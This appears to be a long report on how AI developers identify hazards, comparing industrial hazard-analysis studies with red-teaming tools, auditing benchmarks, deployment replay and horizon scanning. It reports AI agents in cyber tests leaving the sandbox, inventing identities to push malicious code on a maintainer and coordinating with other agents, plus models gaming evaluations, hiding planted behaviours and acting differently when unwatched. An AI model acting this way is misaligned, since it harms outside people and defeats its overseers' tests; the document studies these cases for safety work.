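The 33% figure is the most worrying for AI developers. Anthropic and its testing partner misunderstood each other about internet access, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not know, or did not grasp, that agents were cooperating. Both were failures of management and information. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover such factors mainly in general terms. For example, a team might write "poor communication with the testing partner" without asking whether the partner had disconnected the network.

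Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at different hospitals in the same English trust. Each team had used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then searched the trust's database for incidents with these drugs between January 2006 and January 2009 and found 22 that met their criteria. The teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, the most commonly reported failure.

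Twenty-two incidents are too few for a precise estimate, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong. But the reports were already in the trust's database when the teams met in 2009. The teams therefore left out a recorded hazard, missed doses, that they would have found by searching the database.

### Two teams, two lists

Accident records omit hazards that have not yet caused an accident. A second team might find them, so several researchers have asked separate teams to study the same thing.

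Shebl's group had already compared the two hospital teams in a 2009 paper. According to *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), the teams drew similar maps of the process but had few risks in common, and they disagreed about how severe the shared risks were.

Potts and colleagues compared two hazard identification methods at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group spent two hours on a structured "what if" technique (SWIFT), in which a leader asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA.

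The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group listed 72. The FMEA group's list fully matched 17 of the SWIFT group's risks, partly matched 11, and had nothing similar to the other 33. The FMEA group rated 12 of its own risks as both serious enough for the highest category and worth further analysis. The SWIFT group's list fully matched none of these 12 and had nothing similar to seven of them, including the risk that staff might record the wrong dose.

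Some of the difference comes from wording, because one team's broad entry may cover three of another's. The two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first and settled the rest by discussion. The groups were also small and new to the methods. But the same people led both sessions, and anything they carried over from the first to the second would have made the lists more alike. Potts and colleagues recognise that the comparison cannot show which group was closer to the truth, and conclude only that at least one of the methods falls short.

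Caseley and colleagues found much better agreement. Two companies competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a military vehicle each kept a hazard log. Halfway through, one log had 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. By the end, the logs had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The companies spent almost the same time on the related safety work, 344 and 350 hours. The greater overlap at the end suggests that lists improve when analysts keep working on them, though different auditors matched the logs at each stage.

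Even experienced engineers left out simple things. One company listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other did the reverse. The ministry told the winning company about some of its likely omissions. A regulator that receives reports from several AI developers, as the AI Office does, could also tell each developer what it may have missed, if it can protect the others' confidential information.

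In a larger European exercise, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant, using whatever methods they preferred. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios "differ substantially in detail", but that every team identified the most important events. The teams disagreed far more about likelihood. For a rupture or disconnection between a truck and its unloading arm, the highest frequency estimate was about 25,000 times the lowest.

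This comparison is the most encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The teams received the same documents and the same answers to their questions, and the exercise left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy found the worst gaps. An ammonia plant also has a limited number of tanks, pipes and loading arms that can release a dangerous amount of gas. The seven teams agreed on the most important releases but differed on the details of how they might occur. AI developers could likewise agree that large-scale cyber offence is a severe risk and still write very different accounts of how a model might contribute to it.

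### Why teams miss hazards

Potts and colleagues blame the worst omissions at the warfarin clinic on the diagram, which showed only the tasks that the service controlled. Earlier interviews and incident investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctor, but both groups largely missed these risks. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the procedure.

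Baybutt's *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (2003) lists ten reasons why a team may miss an accident at a chemical plant. He gives no counts, and notes that few writers had examined how well such studies identify accidents, apart from some work by J. R. Taylor on the pitfalls of HAZOP. Several of his reasons concern the team's judgement more than its knowledge. People tend to dismiss scenarios they have never experienced. After finding a serious hazard in one part of the plant, they may feel finished with that part and move on. They may also treat two similar sections as identical and copy the analysis from one to the other, when only one has a relief valve.

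AI developers could copy an analysis too readily in the same way when they use the Code of Practice's exemption for similar models.

Baybutt's firm, Primatech, sells hazard studies, and he writes partly to defend teams against lawyers who say that a missed accident proves negligence, but his reasons are plausible. More than twenty years later, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025) was still publishing advice on ten common oversights. Its first example is a team that writes "potential overpressurization" without saying what would happen next.

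Process Improvement Institute, another consultancy, is more optimistic. It says it has led many thousands of HAZOPs and that, when a study meets its conditions, the study's report already covers the accidents that later occur. It attributes most omissions to clients who declined to have start-up, shutdown and maintenance studied, although it says 70–80% of major accidents happen in such non-routine periods. No outsider seems to have checked these claims, and the consultancy itself decides which studies met the conditions. But its account of the omissions agrees with that of Potts and colleagues, because in both cases somebody had narrowed the study before the team met. For an AI model, the equivalent might be to study the released product and leave out training and internal testing, where OpenAI's agents broke out.

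### A fault tree with missing branches

A reviewer might be expected to notice what a team has left out. An experiment in psychology gives reason for doubt.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew fault trees for a car that will not start. The main branches were causes such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one branch was labelled "all other problems". In one version, experienced mechanics were shown a tree with seven main branches and estimated how many of 100 imagined cases belonged to each. Other mechanics did the same with three of the branches removed.

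Removing branches from a fault tree does not change how often the faults occur, so the cases that belonged to those branches should move to "all other problems". Suppose, in invented figures, that mechanics with the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches that the shorter tree omits and 5 to "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then assign 45 cases to "all other problems". In the experiment reported in *Fault trees*, people increased that branch by much less than they should have. According to the paper's abstract, they were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out.

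Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first, availability, is that people find it harder to think of a cause that the tree does not show. The second, ambiguity, is that people may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under a branch that is shown. The third, credibility, is that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters.

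All three could affect someone who reviews an AI developer's list of risks. If a company gives an outside expert its four categories and asks how much of the total risk falls outside them, the experiment suggests that the expert's answer will be too low. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to give a probability to their "other" category, and analysts who do this while looking at their own finished list are likely to underestimate it too.

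The simplest remedy is for reviewers to write their own list before they open the developer's. This addresses both availability and misplaced trust, because the reviewers have not yet seen the developer's list. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case gave similar advice, recommending that reviewers analyse the pathways to harm themselves. To reduce ambiguity, the developer can define each category narrowly enough that a reviewer can tell what falls outside it. Asking "what is missing?" is also probably better than "is this list adequate?", though the experiment did not compare the two questions.

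Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. This matters for lists of AI risks, which divide some subjects much more finely than others. A reader may think weapons make up more of the danger if a list has separate entries for biological and nuclear weapons than if it has a single entry for both, even if the two lists describe the same risks.

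The experiment is limited evidence about reviewers because its participants estimated how often a familiar fault has each cause and were not asked to search for gaps. Expert reviewers who know that a list may be incomplete might do better. But few people know many ways a new AI model could cause harm, whereas most know several reasons why a car might not start.

### Repositories of AI risks

Reviewers can compare a developer's list of risks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects and sorts risks from published frameworks. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, for a total of more than 1,700 entries. AI CERTs, a training company, gives earlier totals of 777 in 2024 and 1,612 in April 2025.

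Each entry is tied to the framework it came from, so two frameworks that describe the same risk probably produce two entries. The rapid growth therefore does not mean that people discovered a thousand new hazards in little more than a year. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists only seven domains, such as misinformation, and 23 subdomains for sorting the entries.

When the repository was launched, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. A developer that relied only on that framework would therefore have missed those risks, even though others had already documented them.

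Some frameworks are meant to cover only catastrophes or one industry, and the 30% figure counts their deliberate omissions as gaps. But the combined list is itself incomplete, so a framework must cover a smaller share of all existing risks than of the list. For example, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, so frameworks from before then presumably do not describe it.

The repository is most useful for finding omitted hazards, which people outside the team already know about, but it is long. At two minutes an entry, a team would need about 57 hours to consider 1,700 entries for one product, and 340 hours to consider them for each of the six nodes of the coding agent in the earlier example. Similarly, Baybutt thinks a 46-page checklist for chemical plants would tire a team so much that it would lose the benefit. A team could start with the 23 subdomains and read individual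 entries only where a subdomain seems relevant, but it would then rely on its own judgement of relevance and may dismiss a subdomain because it has never seen that kind of harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how its researchers and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. This mapping can show which known risks lawmakers have neglected, but not risks for which the taxonomy has no category.

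### Lists that are exhaustive by construction

A taxonomy can avoid gaps altogether if its categories cover every case by definition. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, attempted this for harms from AI on the scale of a whole society. They asked whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers produce six types:

- harm from AI that many people built, with nobody in particular responsible;
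- effects much bigger than the AI's creators expected;
- effects that the creators expected to be large and good, but that turn out badly;
- harm that the creators knowingly allow as a side effect of something else, such as profit;
- use of AI as a weapon by criminals;
- use of AI as a weapon by states.

A series of yes-or-no questions can sort all possible harms into categories with none left out, because every case falls on one side or the other of each question. But a category can include hazards that nobody has thought of, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category does.

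Critch and Russell's categories are much more informative than "other", but two of them have a similar problem. They cover effects that are bigger or worse than the creators expected, so the creators cannot fill them in from their own expectations. They have to learn about these effects from other sources, such as outsiders, experiments or incidents.

If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had caused damage across society, it would have fallen under the taxonomy's category for effects that were bigger than expected, since OpenAI did not mean its test to affect anyone outside. An analyst at OpenAI could have found the correct category in the taxonomy three years earlier, but nothing in that category would have helped the analyst identify the shared service through which the agents exchanged messages.

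Subdividing a category helps only if someone knows what to divide it by. If "bigger than expected" is split into "escapes from a test", "unexpectedly popular products" and "everything else", the first two are more useful than the original category, but anything nobody has considered will still fall into the third. An exhaustive list of open-ended possibilities always seems to need at least one such category.

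The approach has an advantage over a list compiled from examples, because empty categories are visible. A developer that sorts its scenarios into the six types may discover that it has none in which many companies share responsibility, such as gradual loss of control.

### Is an incomplete study still better than brainstorming?

Supporters of structured methods can accept all these gaps and still argue that a team with a procedure finds more than a team without one. Baybutt ends his list of failures by calling process hazard analysis "the best tool available". The argument is reasonable, since nobody has a complete alternative, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect.

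The best support comes from Guiochet's walking frame, where the guided study found many more hazards than a workshop had. But this was a single case, and the study probably took more working hours than the workshop.

The comparison at the warfarin clinic is harder to interpret because the FMEA group had almost three times as long as the SWIFT group. Potts and colleagues conclude that FMEA was more effective because it identified more risks and more serious ones. Excluding the lunch break, however, the SWIFT group listed about 30 risks an hour and the FMEA group about 13, although the FMEA group also had to score its risks and decide which ones needed more work. The paper also reports the participants' opinions inconsistently. The text says that only the FMEA group thought it had identified new hazards, but the table of answers shows that all five members of the SWIFT group said they had.

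Both groups worked through the same diagram step by step, so neither was brainstorming without help. To test the supporters' claim properly, researchers would need a third group with the same number of hours but no diagram or prompts. None of the studies described here included one, so there are no results from unaided teams to compare with Suokas and Pyy's 55% or the 59% at the antibiotic hospitals.

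The evidence favours spending extra hours on a different method rather than on a longer structured study. At the warfarin clinic, interviews and investigations of past incidents had revealed the most serious risks, and neither workshop identified them. At the antibiotic hospitals, an afternoon with the incident database might have added the missed doses. Interviews and incident records are not a substitute for a structured study, because both workshop groups at the clinic also listed important hazards that the earlier work had not emphasised. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods together. They also suggest that teams record concerns outside the scope of their study and review them regularly to see whether the scope should change.

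Few analysts seem to use more than one method to identify hazards. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method and 12 used two. Lack of time is one likely reason. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 subjects for study and completed eight. They abandoned seven of the others because the people involved were too busy. A quick method that a team uses on all 19 subjects may therefore miss fewer hazards than a thorough one that it uses on only eight.

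## What can red teaming find that a list cannot?

A hazard study such as HAZOP works from a description of a system, so it tends to miss whatever the description leaves out. Red teams run the system itself, so a tester who watches an agent carry out a task may see behaviour that nobody predicted. This happens often. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems exploited loopholes in their training rewards or reached solutions that surprised the experts who built the systems. It argues that models trained on internet-scale data still do this, sometimes in worse ways.

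Red teaming still depends on people to choose the test situations, which determine what it can find, and to decide which results count as hazards. The main forms of red teaming differ in who makes these choices.

| Form | What sets the search space | Who decides that a finding is a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with an open brief | What the experts know and how long they have | The experts, then the developer that hears their concerns |
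| Automated loop of attacker, target and judge | A written description of the failure to provoke | A judge model with a scoring guide |
| Auditing agent | Short scenarios that researchers write | A judge model ranks the conversations, and people read the worst |
| Tests that a model invents | Whatever the inventing model proposes | People who read a report of successes and failures |
| Comparison of model versions | The prompts that researchers give to the model | People who read the groups of changes |
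| Review of real or replayed use | What users have already asked | A model that audits the conversations, sometimes guided by users' reactions |

### A hazard that the test did not score

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

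In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the change, but a person refused it. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

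Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one such action, as did one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort that later agents could build on.

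The evaluation itself did not detect any of this behaviour, which began on 25 July. AISI learned of it on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have ended up with only a table of solved and unsolved challenges. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 using automated scanning and expert reading, which produced most of what AISI now knows about the behaviour.

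AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had considered the risk of open internet access for earlier models and accepted it, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The hazard was therefore more neglected than unforeseen, although AISI had not expected agents to deceive real people so persistently.

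### Human testers and automated auditors

An expert with an open brief can notice that something is odd without having a category for it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. But this is of little use if the developer acts only on findings that fit its existing measurements.

Human testers are also slow, so developers automate the work. In the simplest setup, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answers so that the attacker can focus on what worked. SURF, a tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), starts from a plain description of a failure, such as unwarranted rebuttals of what a user has said, and searches for combinations of prompt features that reliably produce it. This can reveal unsuspected situations in which a listed hazard occurs, but someone must first describe the failure.

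Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives the attacker more freedom. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a scenario in a few sentences. For example, an AI financial adviser discovers that its firm will update it the next day to favour risky investments for every client. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

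Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports a pilot that tested 14 target models on 111 seed scenarios. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so every target went through 555 conversations and received 2,775 scores. The pilot elicited deception, cooperation with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

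Anthropic already knew that models engaged in whistleblowing, meaning that they reported their organisation's apparent wrongdoing without being asked. Testing with Petri showed that they sometimes tried to report even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. The researchers read the transcripts, identified four factors that might influence the behaviour, and tested them in controlled experiments. A developer could not have learned from a list with the entry "whistleblowing" that a model may respond more to narrative patterns in a scenario than to the harm in it.

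Anthropic found in 2025 that models were not especially good at inventing scenarios from scratch, though they could write variations on a seed scenario. People therefore did most of the inventing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 seeds for a total of 181. The researchers describe brainstorming and drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, which is also how people compile lists of hazards. The new seeds include collusion between agents. A developer that used them would have tested for collusion six months before OpenAI's agents cooperated against Hugging Face, although a simulated scenario is very different from 1,200 agents using a shared service.

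Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That presumably includes Mythos 5, whose behaviour still surprised AISI.

### Searching for behaviours that researchers have planted

Nobody knows every bad tendency of the 14 models in Petri's pilot, so nobody can tell what the pilot missed. Researchers can get around this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56 models made for this purpose, using some techniques from earlier work on auditing (Marks and colleagues, 2025).

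Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of one open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then using one of two methods to train it not to confess. An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

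The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Petri's default seeds. The transcripts also changed which behaviours it found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but an animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited effect to the default seeds, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Reading about sabotage gives an auditor less reason to consider animal welfare.

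The best tools used a second model to write a varied batch of prompts for the target. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, while the same techniques without the second model did no better than chat. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the best tool reached 86.6% in one group. The gain was modest for models trained on demonstrations, and largely disappeared when they had also received the stronger training against confession. A developer's accidental side effects probably resemble the demonstrations more than the documents, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

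Some tools revealed good evidence that the agent failed to use. It called the tool too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not form a hypothesis from it.

These success rates also overstate how useful the method would be in a real audit, because the researchers had an answer key and needed only one correct guess in ten. An auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses, which might all be wrong. Planted behaviours are also hazards that somebody has already thought of. However, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

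*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests another approach, in which the auditor further trains the model while adjusting only a limited set of its parameters. The researchers made five models that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. One of them, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. The method could distinguish these models from five control models trained without a hidden behaviour. The models were small, and the paper calls the setup idealised. Still, a test that shows only that a model has a hidden behaviour, and not what it is, could help a developer decide where to use its experts' time.

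### Tests that a model invents

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, replaced the human who writes the scenarios with a model, the "scientist". The scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new one, written as a program. If the proposal is too close to an existing task, the scientist discards it. Otherwise a second model, the "subject", attempts the task several times, and the system records the result and repeats the process.

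With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents a task. Some results were surprising at the time, such as GPT-4o failing to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row but solving a logic puzzle with 17 clues. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marking mostly agreed with the automated marking (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), although the automated judge was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

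Lu and colleagues may have been similarly generous in presenting one of GPT-4o's answers as a surprising success. GPT-4o describes an object as a square pyramid three units high, then gives its total height as five, but a plain pyramid cannot have both heights.

The choice of scientist model made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed the tasks, the system found 2,873 new ones in 46 groups, including subjects that GPT-4o had not raised, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echoes. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as scientist had nevertheless produced consistent collections of tasks. Repeated searches can therefore agree simply because they miss the same things. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, the same advice Potts and colleagues gave for hazard studies. Even after 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were new.

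The system records what a model can and cannot do, but not whether any of it is dangerous. A failure at arithmetic matters far more in a hospital's dosing software than in a party game. Someone has to read the report and judge the danger, and Lu and colleagues advise using their system alongside existing safety tests. They also tested only single text exchanges, whereas the incidents of July 2026 involved agents that took many steps and used tools. Current models would do better than GPT-4o in the scientist role, but testing agents this way would also require realistic environments for them to act in.

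### Comparing versions and replaying conversations

A developer that updates a model can ask what changed, without first deciding what would be bad. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. The researchers take a random sample of real user prompts and represent the change in the model's behaviour on each prompt $i$ as a vector, $\mathbf{v}_i$. They represent each training example $j$ as another vector, $\mathbf{d}_j$, and calculate how closely the two point in the same direction:

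$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the example pushed the model in the direction it changed. Grouping similar rows and columns then reveals patterns, which people review. The groups, which nobody had to specify beforehand, included formatting changes, longer answers and a set of contaminated training examples.

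Red teaming seems well suited to finding emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. It would have found the change only if some of the sampled prompts brought it out and a reviewer recognised a handful of nasty answers as a pattern.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to solve the sampling problem by using its own customers' conversations. The company removes identifying details from recent conversations and cuts each one off before one of the model's replies. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. OpenAI audits these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common each kind will be. After release, it repeats the measurement on real traffic to check its predictions.

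In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, a replay simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, close to chance. This is strong evidence that replay can forecast known categories, but it does not show how many new ones the audit missed. OpenAI also got surprisingly accurate predictions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that were two to three years old. Outside evaluators could therefore use the method without private data, though OpenAI checked the accuracy itself.

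Replaying saved conversations with a new model works better for chat than for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that the conversations do not include. Replay also misses people who will use the new model for things the old one could not do, and a more capable model may be most dangerous in those uses.

After release, users' reactions can also reveal hazards. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read how people respond to an answer and work out what went wrong. A user who writes "I didn't ask you to delete that" reports a hazard without needing a category for it, but only after the deletion has happened.

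### What a judge overlooks

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the coverage of replay depends on simulating enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to detect the misbehaviour in them. Money can solve much of the first problem, but the second is harder because judges mostly recognise harms that somebody has described to them.

Anthropic gave Petri's judge a broad "misaligned behavior" dimension to catch unexpected problems. The judge sometimes used it for transcripts that its instructions excluded, apparently to flag something else notable. Anthropic partly reduced this by adding decoy dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", where the judge could record such things. A team looking for unlisted hazards should therefore read the decoy entries first.

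*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether judges could detect hidden intentions in a model's answers, using ten categories from social science. Detection was unreliable in open-ended settings even under favourable conditions. Part of the difficulty is that the harm is rare. In an invented example, 100 conversations in a million serve a hidden aim, and a judge catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. People would then have to read 10,089 conversations to find the 90. Setting the judge to flag fewer conversations would save time, but it would miss more of the real cases.

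### Models that recognise a test

A red team learns less if the model behaves unusually well because it recognizes that it is being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote old seeds to make them more realistic and added a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which targets showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic tuned these changes against cases where the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test, and has no firm evidence of how much they reduce recognition that the model leaves unstated.

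To make the scenarios believable, researchers moved the opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, and some models missed them. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which a developer reading only the scores could mistake for better behaviour.

The July incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse because it thinks it is being tested. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) recounts how Mythos 5, in one of Anthropic's own evaluations, correctly concluded that it was on the live internet and noted that its actions would be a real attack. It then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. These cases make test results harder to interpret,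 because good behaviour may disappear after release and some bad behaviour may occur only when the model thinks it is being tested.

Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to. A model that passes a test this way has not shown the ability the test was meant to measure, but its use of the loophole may itself be a finding if someone reads the transcript.

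### Rare harms and slow harms

Even a large test covers far fewer conversations than real use. Petri 2.0 runs 362 conversations with each model. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 362 would have about a 0.4% chance of including it, while 700 million weekly users having one conversation each would encounter it 7,000 times a week. Petri's chances are better for the kinds of trouble the researchers had in mind, because its scenarios deliberately steer towards them. For anything else, the random figure is closer to the truth.

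Slow harms are difficult to find because each interaction may look harmless. If a lonely person turns to a chatbot for comfort every night for a year and stops seeing friends, the harm is in the pattern, and no single conversation would reveal it. Gradual loss of control is hard to detect for the same reason, since each company's decision to rely on an AI system may look sensible on its own.

User reactions are a poor guide here too, because people often like flattery. To find hazards like these, researchers would have to follow the same people over months, which is closer to a medical study than to red teaming.

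### Turning a finding into a pathway

A surprising transcript is only an anecdote until someone adds it to the risk model. AISI's analysts could begin by writing their case as a chain of events in which an agent with internet access gets a task it cannot solve by the intended route, looks for help outside the test, invents identities, persuades a maintainer to accept malicious code, and so reaches everyone who uses the project.

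They then have to choose how general to make each step. If the entry covers only open-source projects, a developer might block one website and leave the agent free to deceive people elsewhere. If the entry is just "deception", nobody will know what to change. OpenAI's responders were too narrow in early July, when they treated the agents' takeover of a shared service as a flaw in that service alone.

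The analysts also need to know whether the pathway is new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) discusses several rules for deciding this, which its statistical method requires. One option is to count a failure as new if the existing mitigations would not address it. This rule also suits a risk model, because analysts have to check their safeguards to apply it and cannot file a novel event under a broad old heading. Under this rule, AISI's incident was new, because a human maintainer stopped the malicious code and none of AISI's own controls would have.

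Testers can then experiment to find out which conditions matter, as Anthropic did for whistleblowing. In AISI's case, they could rerun the challenge in a sealed copy of the internet, varying whether the task is solvable and whether the model is explicitly told to leave outsiders alone. The results would help analysts estimate the probability of each step and decide where a safeguard would do most good. AISI is already adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that a task has a legitimate solution.

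A new pathway also gives people something to look for in old records. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and Anthropic found its three incidents this way. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has since disclosed a similar breach. Another misconfigured environment let OpenAI's models reach the public internet during tests by Irregular, which was also the outside partner in Anthropic's case.

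This work takes staff time after the test ends, when a team may be under pressure to release the model. Judging by SaferAI's scores, few companies have promised in writing to do it. A developer could commit to it in one sentence, by requiring that any confirmed finding its safeguards would not have stopped has an entry in the risk model and a named owner before the release decision.

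## What does horizon scanning add, and how accurate has it been?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of risks that have not yet materialised. It can start years before red teaming because scanners work from publications, news, incident records and expert knowledge, and do not need access to the system. A red team needs a model to test, and by the time a developer has one, it may be only weeks from release.

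Horizon scanning includes foresight and early detection. Foresight means reasoning about a harm before anything has happened, which leaves more time to act but relies on weaker evidence. Early detection means noticing the first small events before a large one. In the house with the electric scooter, foresight would be a family member reading that scooters were getting cheaper and guessing that people would soon charge them in their hallways. Early detection would be reading the fire brigade's records of battery fires elsewhere, or hearing that a neighbour's battery had smoked without catching fire. The smoking battery is a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident but did not.

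### How the conservation scans work

Conservation biology has a well-documented protocol for horizon scanning. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) traces it to President George W. Bush's 2006 announcement of a biofuels programme, which the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, thought they could have foreseen these costs if they had been looking, and organised the first annual scan in 2009.

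*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth scan in a series. In it, 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts score items separately, discuss them and score them again.

First, each participant submits two to five little-known issues that could affect conservation in the next five to ten years. The participants consulted an estimated 700 people and submitted 96 issues. The organisers removed six about current funding cuts and merged some duplicates, which left 88.

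Next, each participant privately gives every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. The list comes in three different orders so that tired participants do not all neglect the same issues. The organisers convert the scores to ranks so that generous scorers do not have extra influence. They then drop any issue that more than 55% of the participants had already heard of. Participants can argue for keeping an issue that would otherwise be dropped at this stage, and this time they saved one this way.

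That left 35 issues for a workshop in September 2025. Each participant had examined four or five issues that others had submitted. The group debated each issue and then scored it again, and the 15 with the highest median ranks went into the published scan. Participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the submissions. The organisers scrutinised those two more closely and neither reached the final 15, but two cases are too few to show whether a model could do this work.

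The protocol is cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at £9,000, and they often spent less.

The novelty filter makes a horizon scan's results very different from a hazard list. Sutherland and colleagues left out the funding cuts because they are already happening and are well known in the field, although the same paper discusses how much damage they may do. An AI developer that used the same filter would exclude some of the hazards it most needs to know about. OpenAI's staff were already discussing sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a scan inside the company would probably have rejected sycophancy as too familiar. A developer should keep a separate list of well-known issues and check whether anyone is testing for them.

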